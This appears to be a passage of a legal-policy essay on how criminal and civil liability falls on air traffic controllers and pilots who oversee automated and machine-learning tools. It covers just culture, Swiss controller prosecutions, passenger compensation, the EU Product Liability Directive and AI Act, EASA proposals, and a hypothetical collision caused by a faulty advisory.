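Yaizu is the only case in which the overseers closest to the harm lived to stand trial, and the courts convicted them. The pilots of the crashed airliners died in the accidents, and the Überlingen controller died before the trial. The French cases therefore don't show that courts have become lenient towards overseers. If AF447's copilots had survived, prosecutors could have charged them as direct causes of the crash and would have needed to prove only ordinary negligence.

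The choice of defendants also depended on what the law allowed. French prosecutors can charge a company with manslaughter. Swiss law did not yet provide for corporate criminal liability in 2002, so prosecutors could charge only individuals within Skyguide, and the court convicted managers. Japan's criminal code does not cover organisations in cases of professional negligence, and the state employed the controllers.

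Records of earlier problems were important evidence against Airbus and Air France in the AF447 case. Pilots had reported icing incidents for months, so the companies could not claim that nobody had foreseen the failure. The equivalent for a machine-learning tool would be a log of missed conflicts, false alerts and recommendations that controllers rejected. A provider that keeps such a log will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident, so it has a reason not to keep one unless a regulator requires it.

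In the Yaizu case, the controllers made a plain mistake that was well within their competence to avoid, so their convictions are easier to defend than a conviction for missing a tool's hidden error would be. Even so, the mistake was a slip of the tongue. Under aviation's principle of just culture, employers should not punish honest mistakes of this kind, but the principle does not bind criminal courts. Controllers also have more to fear from prosecution than pilots do, because they work on the ground and usually survive the accidents they are involved in.

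## Just culture: telling honest mistakes from gross negligence

Most slips by pilots and controllers hurt nobody, and often only the person who made the slip knows about it. Employers want to hear about it before the same slip causes an accident, but people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. Under just culture, aviation's compromise, employers and regulators don't punish honest mistakes, so that staff will report them, but they can still punish gross negligence and deliberate violations.

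### The legal definition

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines just culture as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and people who design aircraft equipment must report significant safety events within 72 hours, and get some protection in return.

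| Who might act against the overseer | What the regulation rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Penalising staff on the basis of what a reporter disclosed | Acting on other evidence, such as a radar recording |
| Authority that brings disciplinary or administrative proceedings | Using a report against its author or anyone it mentions | Proceedings based on other evidence |
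| State that knows of an inadvertent breach only through a report | Starting proceedings | Prosecution under national criminal law |

Just culture protects neither wilful misconduct nor a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional care.

Ordinary carelessness falls between an honest mistake and gross negligence. For example, a controller might not notice that the wrong pilot has read back an instruction. The regulation protects that controller too, although the controller may deserve some blame. Just culture therefore gives up some deserved punishment to get information about errors.

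Under ICAO's Annex 13, quoted in ICAO/IFATCA's *Just Culture* (2026), the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to "apportion blame or liability". Other proceedings can still do so. In Switzerland, a single event may lead to a safety investigation, an administrative case, a criminal case and a civil case (Widmer-Kaufmann, 2022).

Just culture still allows for blame. The *Study of Positive Safety Culture and Just Culture* (2025) by IFATCA, the controllers' federation, calls a total no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". If a controller switched off an alert because it was annoying, colleagues would hardly trust an employer that did nothing about it.

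### Comparing an overseer with a peer

Investigators can judge whether an action was commensurate with someone's training by asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same. This is easiest for established tasks. For example, every controller learns to check that the right pilot has read back an instruction correctly, so investigators have a clear standard for judging a lapse.

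The comparison doesn't always help the overseer. In a case about two take-offs on crossing runways at Zurich, a district court thought the controller couldn't fully master the situation, but the cantonal High Court convicted him in 2018. According to Bärtschi (2020), in *Neues aus Literatur und Judikatur*, the High Court accepted that the circumstances were very demanding, but not that every comparable controller would have failed in them. Read literally, this test is harsh, because a controller fails it if even one peer could have coped.

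With a machine-learning system, it is much less clear what a competent peer would do. If a tool recommends an odd but not obviously unsafe turn, one instructor might teach controllers to accept it unless they can see a conflict, while another might teach them to reject any advice they can't explain. The profession has no settled standard for choosing between these approaches.

Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), both controllers, point out in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* that controllers receive no formal training on machine learning or its limits. They argue that it will be hard to blame untrained staff, because almost anything these staff do with the tool is commensurate with their training. This follows from the definition of just culture, but an employer could remove the protection with a short course on neural networks that never showed controllers how their own tool fails.

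A controller who gets strange advice from a colleague can ask for the reason and judge it. If an AI tool gives no reason, the controller can judge only the advice, and investigators may later be tempted to compare the controller with the tool instead of with a peer. Federico Franchina, a professor of transport law, asks whether AI will become a benchmark for human decisions and whether its suggestions could be evidence against a controller. The tool may have used data that no controller had, so even if it was right, a good controller might not have agreed with it.

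Updates also make experience with a system less reliable. Baumgartner and Malakis say that machine-learning systems change their behaviour over time. Aviation's systems generally stay fixed between updates, but an update can change their behaviour overnight. Suppose a controller has learned that a tool underestimates how fast one type of aircraft climbs, and allows extra room for it. If an update corrects the estimate, the controller's habit may put the aircraft too close to another one. The controller can fairly be compared only with peers who had used the old version and had the same notice of the change. To make that comparison, the service provider has to keep old versions of its software.

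### The double bind

Suppose a tool warns that two aircraft will lose separation in two minutes and advises the controller to turn one of them right. The controller suspects that the turn will bring it close to a third aircraft and would prefer a descent, but has only twenty seconds to decide, too little time to check.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller follows it** | Nothing happens and nobody asks about it | The aircraft come too close, and the controller "should have checked" |
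| **Controller rejects it** | If the descent goes wrong, the controller "ignored a correct warning" | If the descent works, perhaps nobody learns that the tool was wrong |

Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports European air traffic management, calls this a double bind in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024). The overseer is easy to blame for a bad result, whichever choice they make.

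Controllers may risk more blame by rejecting an AI's advice than by following it. IFATCA expects that a controller who rejects advice will almost certainly be liable if separation is then lost, even if following the advice was optional. Its exemption covers losses of separation caused by a resolution advisory, but not a controller who rejects one in good faith. Kirwan expects people who are worried about blame to agree with the AI in unclear cases. This would look like automation bias in the records, even though the controller had noticed the problem and deliberately chosen to agree.

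Controllers can also be blamed for leaving an optional tool switched off. Kirwan notes that after an accident, investigators would ask whether the tool could have prevented it.

Fear of blame could also make reports less useful. A controller might truthfully write, "I thought the AI might be right, but I preferred to rely on my own experience." Kirwan warns that this sentence could cause problems in court. If controllers leave it out, engineers lose the best explanation of why people reject the tool's advice. This is a reasoned forecast, since Kirwan's paper draws on three experts' assessment of future systems and not on reports from controllers who use them.

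An employer can ease the double bind by judging the controller's decision without considering its outcome. If twenty of the controller's peers face the same display in a simulator, and twelve follow the advice while eight reject it, neither choice is gross negligence. The peers must not know the outcome, or they may judge harshly. Kirwan recalls that after the first 737 MAX crash, some pilots said publicly that the crew should have known what to do.

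Regulators could instead settle the matter with a rule, as ICAO did for pilots who receive conflicting instructions from a controller and a collision-avoidance system. For example, controllers might have to follow the tool unless they could identify a specific conflict that its advice would create. If the rule led to a bad result, the people who wrote the rule and approved the tool would have to explain why.

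### Franchina's sliding scale

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle*, an article for EUROCONTROL's magazine *HindSight*, Franchina (2023) argues that it would be "unfair, wrong, and even unethical" to place all the responsibility on people and their oversight duty. Until now, he writes, people have known a machine's inputs, how it works and what outputs to expect, so inquiries have looked for human mistakes. With AI, the machine itself can be wrong in ways the overseer can't inspect.

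This overstates the contrast with older machines. The pilots of the first 737 MAX to crash didn't know MCAS existed. But the history of conventional automation strengthens Franchina's conclusion, since it was already unfair to expect people to correct a system nobody had explained to them. The article's idea of sharing responsibility "between humans and machines" is weaker, since only people and organisations can bear responsibility.

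Franchina prefers a sliding scale for AI liability and rejects both strict liability and fixed transparency standards. Courts would keep the traditional tests of intent and causation when people supervise the AI or when it is transparent, but the requirements for liability would change when it acts autonomously or lacks transparency.

The scale therefore measures two things, and they don't always go together.

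| | Transparent AI | Opaque AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A person supervises** | Traditional tests | Both rules apply |
| **The AI acts autonomously** | Both rules apply | Changed requirements |

A controller who supervises an opaque tool is in the top right-hand cell. Overseers most need an answer in this case, but Franchina's wording supports both keeping the traditional tests and changing them. He also doesn't specify how the requirements would change, or whether the change would make it easier to hold the maker liable, harder to hold the controller liable, or both.

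Franchina also doesn't say who should place a system on the scale. Developers would be a poor choice. Kirwan warns that they may understate their tools' autonomy, because more autonomous tools need more work to certify. Franchina's scale would give them a second reason, since describing a tool as supervised would preserve the traditional tests for the person supervising it. A regulator could use EASA's levels, but those describe a system's design, not whether the controller had twenty seconds or ten minutes. A court could consider the time available, but the controller would learn where the tool stood on the scale only after the accident.

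The scale also fits criminal law badly. To convict someone of negligently disrupting public transport, Swiss prosecutors must prove negligence, a concrete danger to someone's life or health, and a causal link between the two (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *6B_427/2021*, 2022). A court can reduce the penalty for a controller who had little control, but it can't find the controller 40% guilty. If it relaxed the causation test to hold a system's maker liable, it could convict engineers without proof that their carelessness had endangered anyone. A scale suits compensation better because a court can divide a sum of money.

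Franchina fears that the traditional tests won't work with black-box systems, because they depend on what was foreseeable and on the basis for a decision. This is a serious difficulty in a case against the system's maker, but in a case against an overseer, the court can ask what the controller saw, knew and had time to do without knowing how the neural network reached its output. If the controller could not have foreseen the error, the ordinary test of negligence should already lead to an acquittal.

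### Whether the definition needs to change

Franchina thinks the just culture principle should stay as it is but take account of AI. Baumgartner and Malakis would redefine it. In a 2025 paper, IFATCA agrees with them that terms such as "honest error" and "gross negligence" need new definitions.

New definitions may not achieve much. Langejan (2023), in *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'*, concludes that it is unrealistic to expect one common European understanding of where unacceptable behaviour begins. In a review of the regulation's first five years, the European Commission credited it with more and better reports but found the just culture provisions hard to put into practice. The regulation's wording can already cover machine learning, because it refers to whatever training and experience the person had, but an agreed standard for using a particular tool is still missing.

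Other parts of IFATCA's paper would help supply one. IFATCA wants the parties to specify the tasks of the people and the tools, the performance expected in each task, and the penalties or incentives for different kinds of error. For example, a provider might find in simulations that trained controllers reject nine out of ten bad recommendations when they have a minute, but only four out of ten when they have twenty seconds. It would then be normal for a controller with twenty seconds to miss a bad recommendation. IFATCA also proposed a policy that controllers must know their duties when they use AI, with accountability for decisions "clearly delineated". If controllers' skills fade because their employer doesn't provide enough training, IFATCA wants the employer to reduce traffic to a level they can handle when the system fails.

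Kirwan also warns that once a regulator has certified a tool as fit for purpose, people may assume that any remaining error was the overseer's. Kirwan therefore opposes legal exemptions for developers and wants overseers to have a way to establish whether the AI made the mistake, but admits that even a detailed analysis of the AI's data may be inconclusive.

Employers could act on much of this without new legislation. The EU regulation requires each organisation to adopt internal just culture rules after consulting staff representatives. Under a European declaration published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), the rules should also define who judges whether behaviour is unacceptable, and how. An air traffic service could use its rules to promise staff the same treatment whether they follow or reject a tool's advice, when either choice was reasonable at the time.

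### The Swiss controller cases

Such a promise does not bind prosecutors. Swiss courts have tried several controllers employed by Skyguide, the provider in the Überlingen case, for mistakes that involved no machine-learning system.

| Incident | What the controller did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, March 2011 | Cleared two airliners for take-off on crossing runways almost simultaneously | Acquitted, convicted on appeal, then cleared by the Federal Supreme Court in 2019 |
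| Zurich, August 2012 | Cleared an airliner for take-off four seconds after telling a light aircraft to continue towards a crossing runway | Convicted, then acquitted on appeal; Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2022 |
| Swiss airspace, April 2013 | Cleared the wrong aircraft to climb | Convicted; Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2019 |
| Meiringen, August 2016 | Gave a fighter pilot an altitude of 10,000 feet instead of 15,000 | Convicted of negligent homicide by a military appeal court in 2025, with a further appeal possible |

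The 2013 case best shows the difference between just culture and criminal law. A Ryanair crew asked to climb without giving their call sign. The controller assumed that the request came from another Ryanair flight and cleared that one to climb. The first crew read back the clearance with their own call sign, but the controller didn't react, and they climbed towards a TAP Air Portugal aircraft. A ground-based warning sounded 46 seconds after the readback. Nobody was hurt, but according to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's *TPF 2019 8* (2019), the two aircraft came within 0.8 nautical miles horizontally and 650 feet vertically, when they should have been at least five miles or 1,000 feet apart.

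The court gave the controller a suspended penalty of 18,000 Swiss francs. He was not the only person held responsible, as prosecutors also penalised the Ryanair pilot. IFATCA's *The Swiss Justice System is setting new unheard-of standards* complained that the courts had convicted an individual for "a system shortcoming". That description is too generous to the controller, because he had two chances to notice the mix-up and missed both. But VISCHER's *Conviction of air traffic controller* (2019), an analysis by a Swiss law firm, describes his fault as slight or simple negligence, which just culture would normally protect.

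Two parts of the courts' reasoning could matter for overseers of AI. According to VISCHER, the Supreme Court held that controllers must anticipate other people's mistakes. A prosecutor might argue that they must anticipate a tool's mistakes too, although controllers know much more about how pilots go wrong than about how a tool does. The Federal Criminal Court also decided that the warning systems' success didn't remove the danger, since they exist to warn of it. A controller therefore can't count on being rescued by a second automated system as a defence.

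The acquittals give controllers little more security. In the 2012 incident the aircraft came much closer, to about 265 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically. The Supreme Court still found no sufficiently concrete danger, partly because the controller had a credible plan and had corrected the situation twice. Skyguide welcomed the earlier acquittal as confirmation that the controller hadn't been negligent, but the Supreme Court's decision was about danger. The 2019 acquittal didn't establish a right to just culture either. According to ATC Network's *Appeal by air traffic controller approved by Federal Tribunal*, that controller had reported the 2011 incident voluntarily, and still spent years in court.

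In the fighter case, the judges acknowledged the stress, the controller's level of training and a radar more than 60 years old, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss military jet crash*. They still convicted him, because the pilot was entitled to trust the instruction. An overseer can therefore be convicted even when the court recognizes that the employer's equipment was outdated.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the courts independent. An airline or air traffic service that could decide which of its employees were immune from prosecution would also be protecting itself, and passengers have no say in its internal rules. VISCHER argues, however, that criminal law should be the last resort, and that courts undermine open reporting when they rely on safety investigators' findings. Switzerland's civil aviation office, BAZL, believes that weak protection has led to too few reports, with too little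 detail.

The Swiss government sent parliament a revision of the Aviation Act in November 2025. Swissinfo reports that the revision would put just culture into law. The lower house passed it by 130 votes to 60 in June 2026, according to AeCS's *LFG Amendment Passed by a Clear Majority in the National Council* (2026). Even a strong version of the law would have to leave the courts to decide what counts as gross negligence.

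### Protection for one party, responsibility for none

A critic could accept all of this and still object that just culture can spare a controller from punishment without making the AI's maker or the controller's employer responsible for anything. If every party used it to avoid blame, there could be a responsibility gap even where someone was at fault.

The EU regulation partly supports this objection. It protects "front-line operators or other persons", so a maker's engineer who reports a fault can also benefit. It also bars organisations and authorities from using reports to attribute blame or liability to anyone. Even if fifty controllers reported that the same tool kept missing the same conflict, lawyers for an injured passenger would still have to prove the maker's negligence with other evidence.

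But the reports do create a duty to act. National authorities must monitor what organisations do about reported hazards and step in if the response is inadequate. After fifty reports, the provider has to fix the tool, restrict its use or explain to the authority why neither is necessary. This makes the provider accountable for preventing further errors, but it doesn't compensate anyone for past ones.

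## How the law divides duties and compensation

People injured in an air accident, and the families of those killed, need compensation whether or not anyone fixes the tool that contributed to the accident. They can often get at least some compensation without proving that a pilot or controller did anything wrong, and the pilot or controller seldom pays it personally.

### What an airline owes its passengers

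The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, covers most international passenger flights, and EU law extends its rules to domestic flights by EU airlines. If an accident on board kills or injures a passenger, the airline owes compensation in two tiers.

In the first tier, the airline is strictly liable for the losses a passenger or family can prove, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund. The limit rose from 128,821 SDR on December 28, 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024). ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) puts the new limit at about US$202,500. The airline can pay less than the proven loss only if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the harm.

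Above that limit, the airline's liability is uncapped. The standard ticket notice from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2024), states that there are "no financial limits in respect of death or bodily injury". But the airline can contest this part of a claim by showing that it was not negligent, according to *Soaring limits airline liability under Montreal Convention 1999* by the South African law firm Deneys. The treaty puts the burden of proof on the airline and counts the negligence of its staff and agents as its own. Alternatively, the airline can prove that the harm was due solely to someone else's negligence.

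An airline therefore can't avoid liability in the first tier by blaming its software. In the second tier, it has a financial reason to defend its pilots, because it would lose the first defence if a pilot had been careless. This counters the incentive to call an accident pilot error and change nothing. The second defence is less helpful to overseers as a group, since an airline that relies on it may argue that a controller on the ground was solely at fault.

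### When a negligent overseer has an employer

Most legal systems make employers pay for negligence that their staff commit at work, a rule known as vicarious liability. In many countries victims can also sue the pilot or controller, but they have little reason to, because the employer has insurance and far more money.

In the United States, people harmed by an FAA controller's negligence on the job must sue the federal government instead of the controller. But Congress exempted the government from liability for decisions that involve policy discretion, and in 1984 the Supreme Court applied this exemption to the FAA's methods of certifying aircraft. Suppose SMART sends too many aircraft into one sector and two of them collide. If a victim's family accuses the FAA of introducing the tool too early, the government may respond that this was a policy choice, for which it doesn't have to pay.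 A claim that the controller was careless doesn't face this obstacle, so the family's lawyers may build the case around the controller, even if they think the agency was more at fault. The controller wouldn't owe anything but would be the focus of a public trial.

Employers sometimes have a right to recover compensation they have paid from the employee who caused the harm. In 1957, Britain's highest court allowed this against a lorry driver who had injured his father, a colleague. The ruling was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to use it except in cases such as wilful misconduct. German labour courts require nothing from employees who were only slightly negligent, a share of the compensation for ordinary negligence, and normally the full amount for gross negligence. A German overseer therefore risks paying the most for gross negligence, which just culture does not protect either.

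### Claims against the maker

Victims can also claim from the maker under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes strict liability for defective products. It explicitly covers software, including AI systems, however the maker supplies it; the 1985 directive left unclear whether software was a product. An air navigation service provider that develops a tool for its own use counts as the maker. Tools already on the market stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification can make a tool count as a new product.

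A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and three of those in the directive are especially relevant to overseers:

- Where a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A missed conflict would therefore count against a conflict alert, though a maker could still argue that nobody was entitled to expect a perfect one.
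- Courts consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble includes some misuse in this, and gives the example of a machine's user who loses concentration. A maker whose tool is safe only if a controller never stops concentrating would be in a weak position.
- If a product can learn after its release, courts consider the effect of that learning. This matters little while aviation's systems stay fixed between updates.

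Makers also remain liable for longer. Under the old rules, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect came from an update the maker controlled, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If controllers report in March that a tool misjudges slow climbs, and the maker could have corrected it by June but didn't, the maker can't defend itself by showing that the tool worked well when it went on sale.

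The maker still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded it. This defence is narrower than Matthias's complaint that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. Engineers who could not have predicted a particular output may have been able to discover that the tool was unreliable in hot weather.

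Claimants must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This is hard for a bereaved family whose case depends on the parameters of a neural network, so the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible. The court must presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If the technology is so complex that proof would still be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it.

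The maker also can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else helped cause the harm. If a defective tool gives bad advice and a controller carelessly accepts it, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. It can then seek a contribution from the controller's employer.

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. An airline that lost an aircraft would therefore have to claim in contract or negligence.

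The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims easier when AI was involved. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so negligence claims against airlines and air traffic services still depend on national law.

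The loss is small for a tool that only gives advice, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which an AI system advised a person who then decided and acted. A controller who reads out a tool's bad recommendation would be one such case. The drafters thought these cases were no harder to prove than any others, since the harm could be traced to a human act, but they overlooked how hard it may be to tell whether the person should have known better.

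Airlines, employers and manufacturers pay nearly all the compensation, so the complaint that it is unfair to hold overseers solely responsible is chiefly about prosecution, discipline and reputation. When an employer's insurance pays damages on a controller's behalf, the controller can still lose their licence or get a criminal record.

### Oversight duties in the AI Act

Punishment normally depends on who broke a duty, so it matters who the law gives duties to. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act divide the work of human oversight between two organisations and give no duty to the individual overseer. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually its maker) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, interpreting or disregarding its output, and stopping it. Under Article 26, the organisation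 that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

This fits the third premise of the argument for overseers, that others decide whether the overseer can succeed. If these articles had applied to the reviewer with three hundred proposals a day, the employer would have had to explain how one person could review that many.

However, the two articles don't apply directly to aviation products, which the Act leaves to aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when it makes certain rules on AI in aviation. That section includes Article 14, so the Commission must consider the duty to design for oversight. Article 108 doesn't require it to consider the duty to appoint competent overseers and support them, because that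 duty is in Article 26, which is in Section 3.

Existing aviation law partly fills this gap, because airlines and air traffic services must already use qualified staff and manage safety risks. But a licence to control air traffic doesn't show that someone can supervise a particular neural network. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses doesn't fill the gap either, because it includes safety components for managing road traffic but not air traffic.

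An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, has also delayed the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. In aviation, though, overseers will get little from the Act until EASA and the Commission turn its principles into aviation rules.

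### EASA's proposed rules

EASA began this work with rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list controller licensing and air traffic management among the areas of regulation affected. On November 10, 2025, the agency published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, for three months of public comment. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to fit these specifications into the rules for each area of aviation.

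In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) listed the first notice among its recent work but did not list a second. The specifications are not binding until EASA and the Commission complete the process. The table draws on that paper and on EASA's comments in a trade article, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Party | What EASA expects |
|---|---|
| Maker | Define the conditions in which the system will work, use data that represent them, test the system's performance and robustness, and explain its limits and outputs |
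| Operating organisation | Assess the risks, measure performance in service, detect deviations, keep traceable records and introduce updates through a controlled process |
| Overseer | Complete training, understand the system's limits and intervene when necessary, in a role that is clear and workable |

The overseer's ability to meet their duties depends on the maker and the employer meeting theirs. A controller can't understand limits that the maker never identified, or intervene when the employer has made the role unworkable. EASA writes that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. Applicants would need evidence to answer honestly, such as the share of inserted errors that ordinary controllers catch in a simulator.

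EASA also suggests that regulators ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not suggest an answer.

One part of EASA's approach could work against overseers. EASA would scrutinise AI tools used by approved organisations according to how much people rely on their output. If someone fully and independently verifies all of a tool's output, the tool may need no qualification, the formal process of showing that it can be trusted. The principle is sensible, because a tool can do little harm if its errors are always caught. But it gives an organisation a reason to write "the technician verifies every image" in its manual. If the technician has only eight seconds for each image, the tool has avoided scrutiny because of a check that nobody can perform, and the manual will be evidence against the technician when a crack is missed. A regulator could prevent this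 by requiring proof that the verification works before reducing scrutiny of the tool.

The records that EASA wants could also protect or incriminate an overseer. A log might show that the tool gave the same bad advice to thirty other controllers, or that the overseer had ignored four warnings. In Halldale's article, the European Cockpit Association demands that nobody use the data that pilots generate to punish them. A complete ban on using the data would also exclude evidence that might clear a pilot whom everyone else was blaming.

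In June, EASA (2026) released further draft technical guidance, covering operations in which the human is remote or absent. A flight school's head of training told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that decide and act, even under human supervision. In the meantime, overseers will mostly receive advice and act on it themselves, so they will usually take the last action before an accident.

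### When a remote pilot stays responsible

On May 20, 2026, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published its final report on drones and other aircraft without a crew on board. The government must now decide what to do with the recommendations, according to the Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* project page.

The Law Commission wants to keep a sharp line between remotely piloted and autonomous flight. If anyone can intervene during the flight, that person is a remote pilot and the flight is remotely piloted. If nobody can, the flight is autonomous. In the summary of its report *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the Commission accepts that this sets a low threshold for being a pilot. Someone who watches several aircraft fly themselves, and would override them only in exceptional cases, is the pilot of all of them. Some companies and others in the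 industry had suggested a new legal role of "flight supervisor" for such a person, but the Commission rejected the idea for now because the role would be hard to distinguish from that of a remote pilot.

On commercial flights, the remote pilot would have the same responsibilities as the commander of an ordinary aircraft. On a small passenger aircraft, this would include ultimate legal responsibility for pre-flight checks, even when ground staff or the aircraft's own systems do them. The Commission wants these flights to be as safe as flights with a pilot on board. It adds that making one person legally responsible promotes clarity, which helps safety.

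This is a good reason to give one person a duty, but the power to intervene is too broad a test for blame. Suppose a remote pilot supervises eight aircraft, and two raise an alarm at the same moment. Each problem takes 40 seconds to solve and will cause a crash if it isn't solved within 60. No pilot could save both aircraft, yet the legal definition covers both flights because the pilot could have intervened in either one. Whoever decided that one person could watch eight aircraft made the important mistake.

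The Law Commission did not recommend a maximum number of aircraft per pilot and would leave the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, to decide this case by case, with extra safeguards. The fairness of the remote pilot's position would then depend heavily on whether the CAA based the number on emergencies like this one or on quiet periods.

When nobody can intervene in a flight, responsibility moves towards the organisation operating it. For certain drone flights, the Commission recommends requiring the organisation to use an aircraft that can avoid collisions and obey the limits of its permission by itself. Existing rules require the organisation to assign these tasks to someone, which the Commission thinks would be difficult without a pilot. For autonomous passenger flights, the Commission considered that it had too little evidence to make a formal recommendation, but its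 broad view is that the organisation should take over the pilot's responsibilities and answer for overall safety. Staff could still do some of the work, but naming an employee for the paperwork would not transfer the organisation's legal responsibility to that employee.

The most awkward flights switch between autonomous and piloted operation. A drone might fly autonomously over the sea and hand control to a pilot near the coast. The Commission found too little evidence to recommend a general change in the law to allow this. If the government does allow it, the Commission wants rules on the conditions for a handover and on who is legally responsible before, during and after it. The Commission does not specify who should be responsible during the handover, when the overseer is most likely to take on a problem without knowing enough to solve it.

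### Whether pilots should have a driver's immunity

The UK has already settled much of this for cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who sits in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car but is not driving it. While the self-driving feature is on, this person can't be guilty of offences arising from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The company behind the car, the authorised self-driving entity, must answer to the regulator for how the car drives and can be prosecuted for hiding safety information.

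Despite the immunity, the user-in-charge must be sober and insured. If the car signals the user to take over, the immunity ends after a set transition period, and the user is then responsible like any other driver.

Under this Act, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to step in at once. A user-in-charge who was reading a book is therefore immune, even if they could have taken the wheel. By contrast, a remote pilot who was reading when they could have pressed an override is still the pilot and has probably neglected a duty.

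The same immunity would be wrong for most pilots today. Airlines pay them to monitor the flight, no certified airliner can fly without them, and they share the work with the automation throughout. A captain who switched on the autopilot and stopped monitoring would be immune just when passengers needed the captain's attention. A car can also slow down and stop if its user doesn't take over, but an airliner at 35,000 feet can't.

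The immunity would suit a system that EASA had approved to fly part of a route without monitoring. If the rules let the crew rest during that time, it would be plainly unfair to prosecute them for an error they were not required to watch for. Aviation already has a similar rule for air traffic controllers, who are not responsible for keeping an aircraft separated from others while its crew follows a collision-avoidance system's instructions.

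The transition period would need the most care. A regulator should set it by testing how long rested and tired pilots take to understand a situation, with the confusing alarms that accompany a real failure. Otherwise the immunity could end after ten seconds when the problem takes thirty to understand, and the pilot would be liable for the other twenty. This immunity would not protect a controller who uses an advisory tool, because the tool only advises and the controller gives the instruction.

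### A collision after a faulty advisory

Suppose it is 2030, EASA's proposals have become law, and a controller in an EU country is handling fourteen aircraft. A machine-learning tool that went on sale in 2028 recommends that a passenger jet descend, because it predicts that a heavy cargo aircraft will have climbed out of the way in time. But heavy aircraft climb slowly on very hot days like this one, and few of the tool's training examples came from such days. The controller has about twenty seconds, sees nothing odd and passes on the instruction. Warnings from the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems come too late, and the two aircraft collide, killing 100 passengers and both crews.

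Suppose each passenger's family can prove a loss of 500,000 SDR. The airline owes each family 151,880 SDR, or about 15.2 million in total, whether or not it was at fault. It does not owe the remaining 348,120 SDR per family if it proves that neither its crew nor anyone else working for it was negligent.

The families can claim the rest from the tool's maker if the tool was defective. They have a good case, because the tool was meant to keep aircraft apart but brought two together in hot weather, which is foreseeable. The maker can't reduce their claim by arguing that the controller should have noticed. The families can also claim from the air navigation service provider if the controller or the managers were negligent. The airline can try to recover its 15.2 million from the provider or the maker.

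The families can claim against the airline or the maker without showing that the controller did anything wrong. Each family would be 348,120 SDR short only if a court decided that the tool was as safe as anyone could expect and that nobody had been negligent. Their need for the money would not make it fairer to close that gap by blaming a careful controller.

| Party | What it might pay | Duty it may have broken | Possible punishment |
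|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | The first 151,880 SDR per family, and more if it can't prove a defence | None, if the crew followed a normal instruction | Unlikely |
| Maker | The families' full losses, if the tool was defective | To use data that represent real conditions and to state the tool's limits | Fines or loss of approval, and manslaughter charges in countries that can prosecute companies |
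| Air navigation service provider | The families' losses, if its staff or managers were negligent | To train controllers, monitor the tool and give overseers a workable task | Restrictions on its certificate, and manslaughter charges unless the state is exempt |
| Controller | Very probably nothing | To keep the aircraft apart | Prosecution, loss of licence, dismissal |

The maker most clearly broke its duty to examine the gaps in its data and warn the provider about hot days. If it did warn the provider, but the provider left the warning out of its training, the provider is more at fault. If the provider passed the warning on and the display showed the cargo aircraft's slow climb for three minutes, the controller is also at fault, regardless of what either company pays.

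In the original version, the controller does not deserve blame because they had only twenty seconds and no warning, but several features of the law still leave them exposed.

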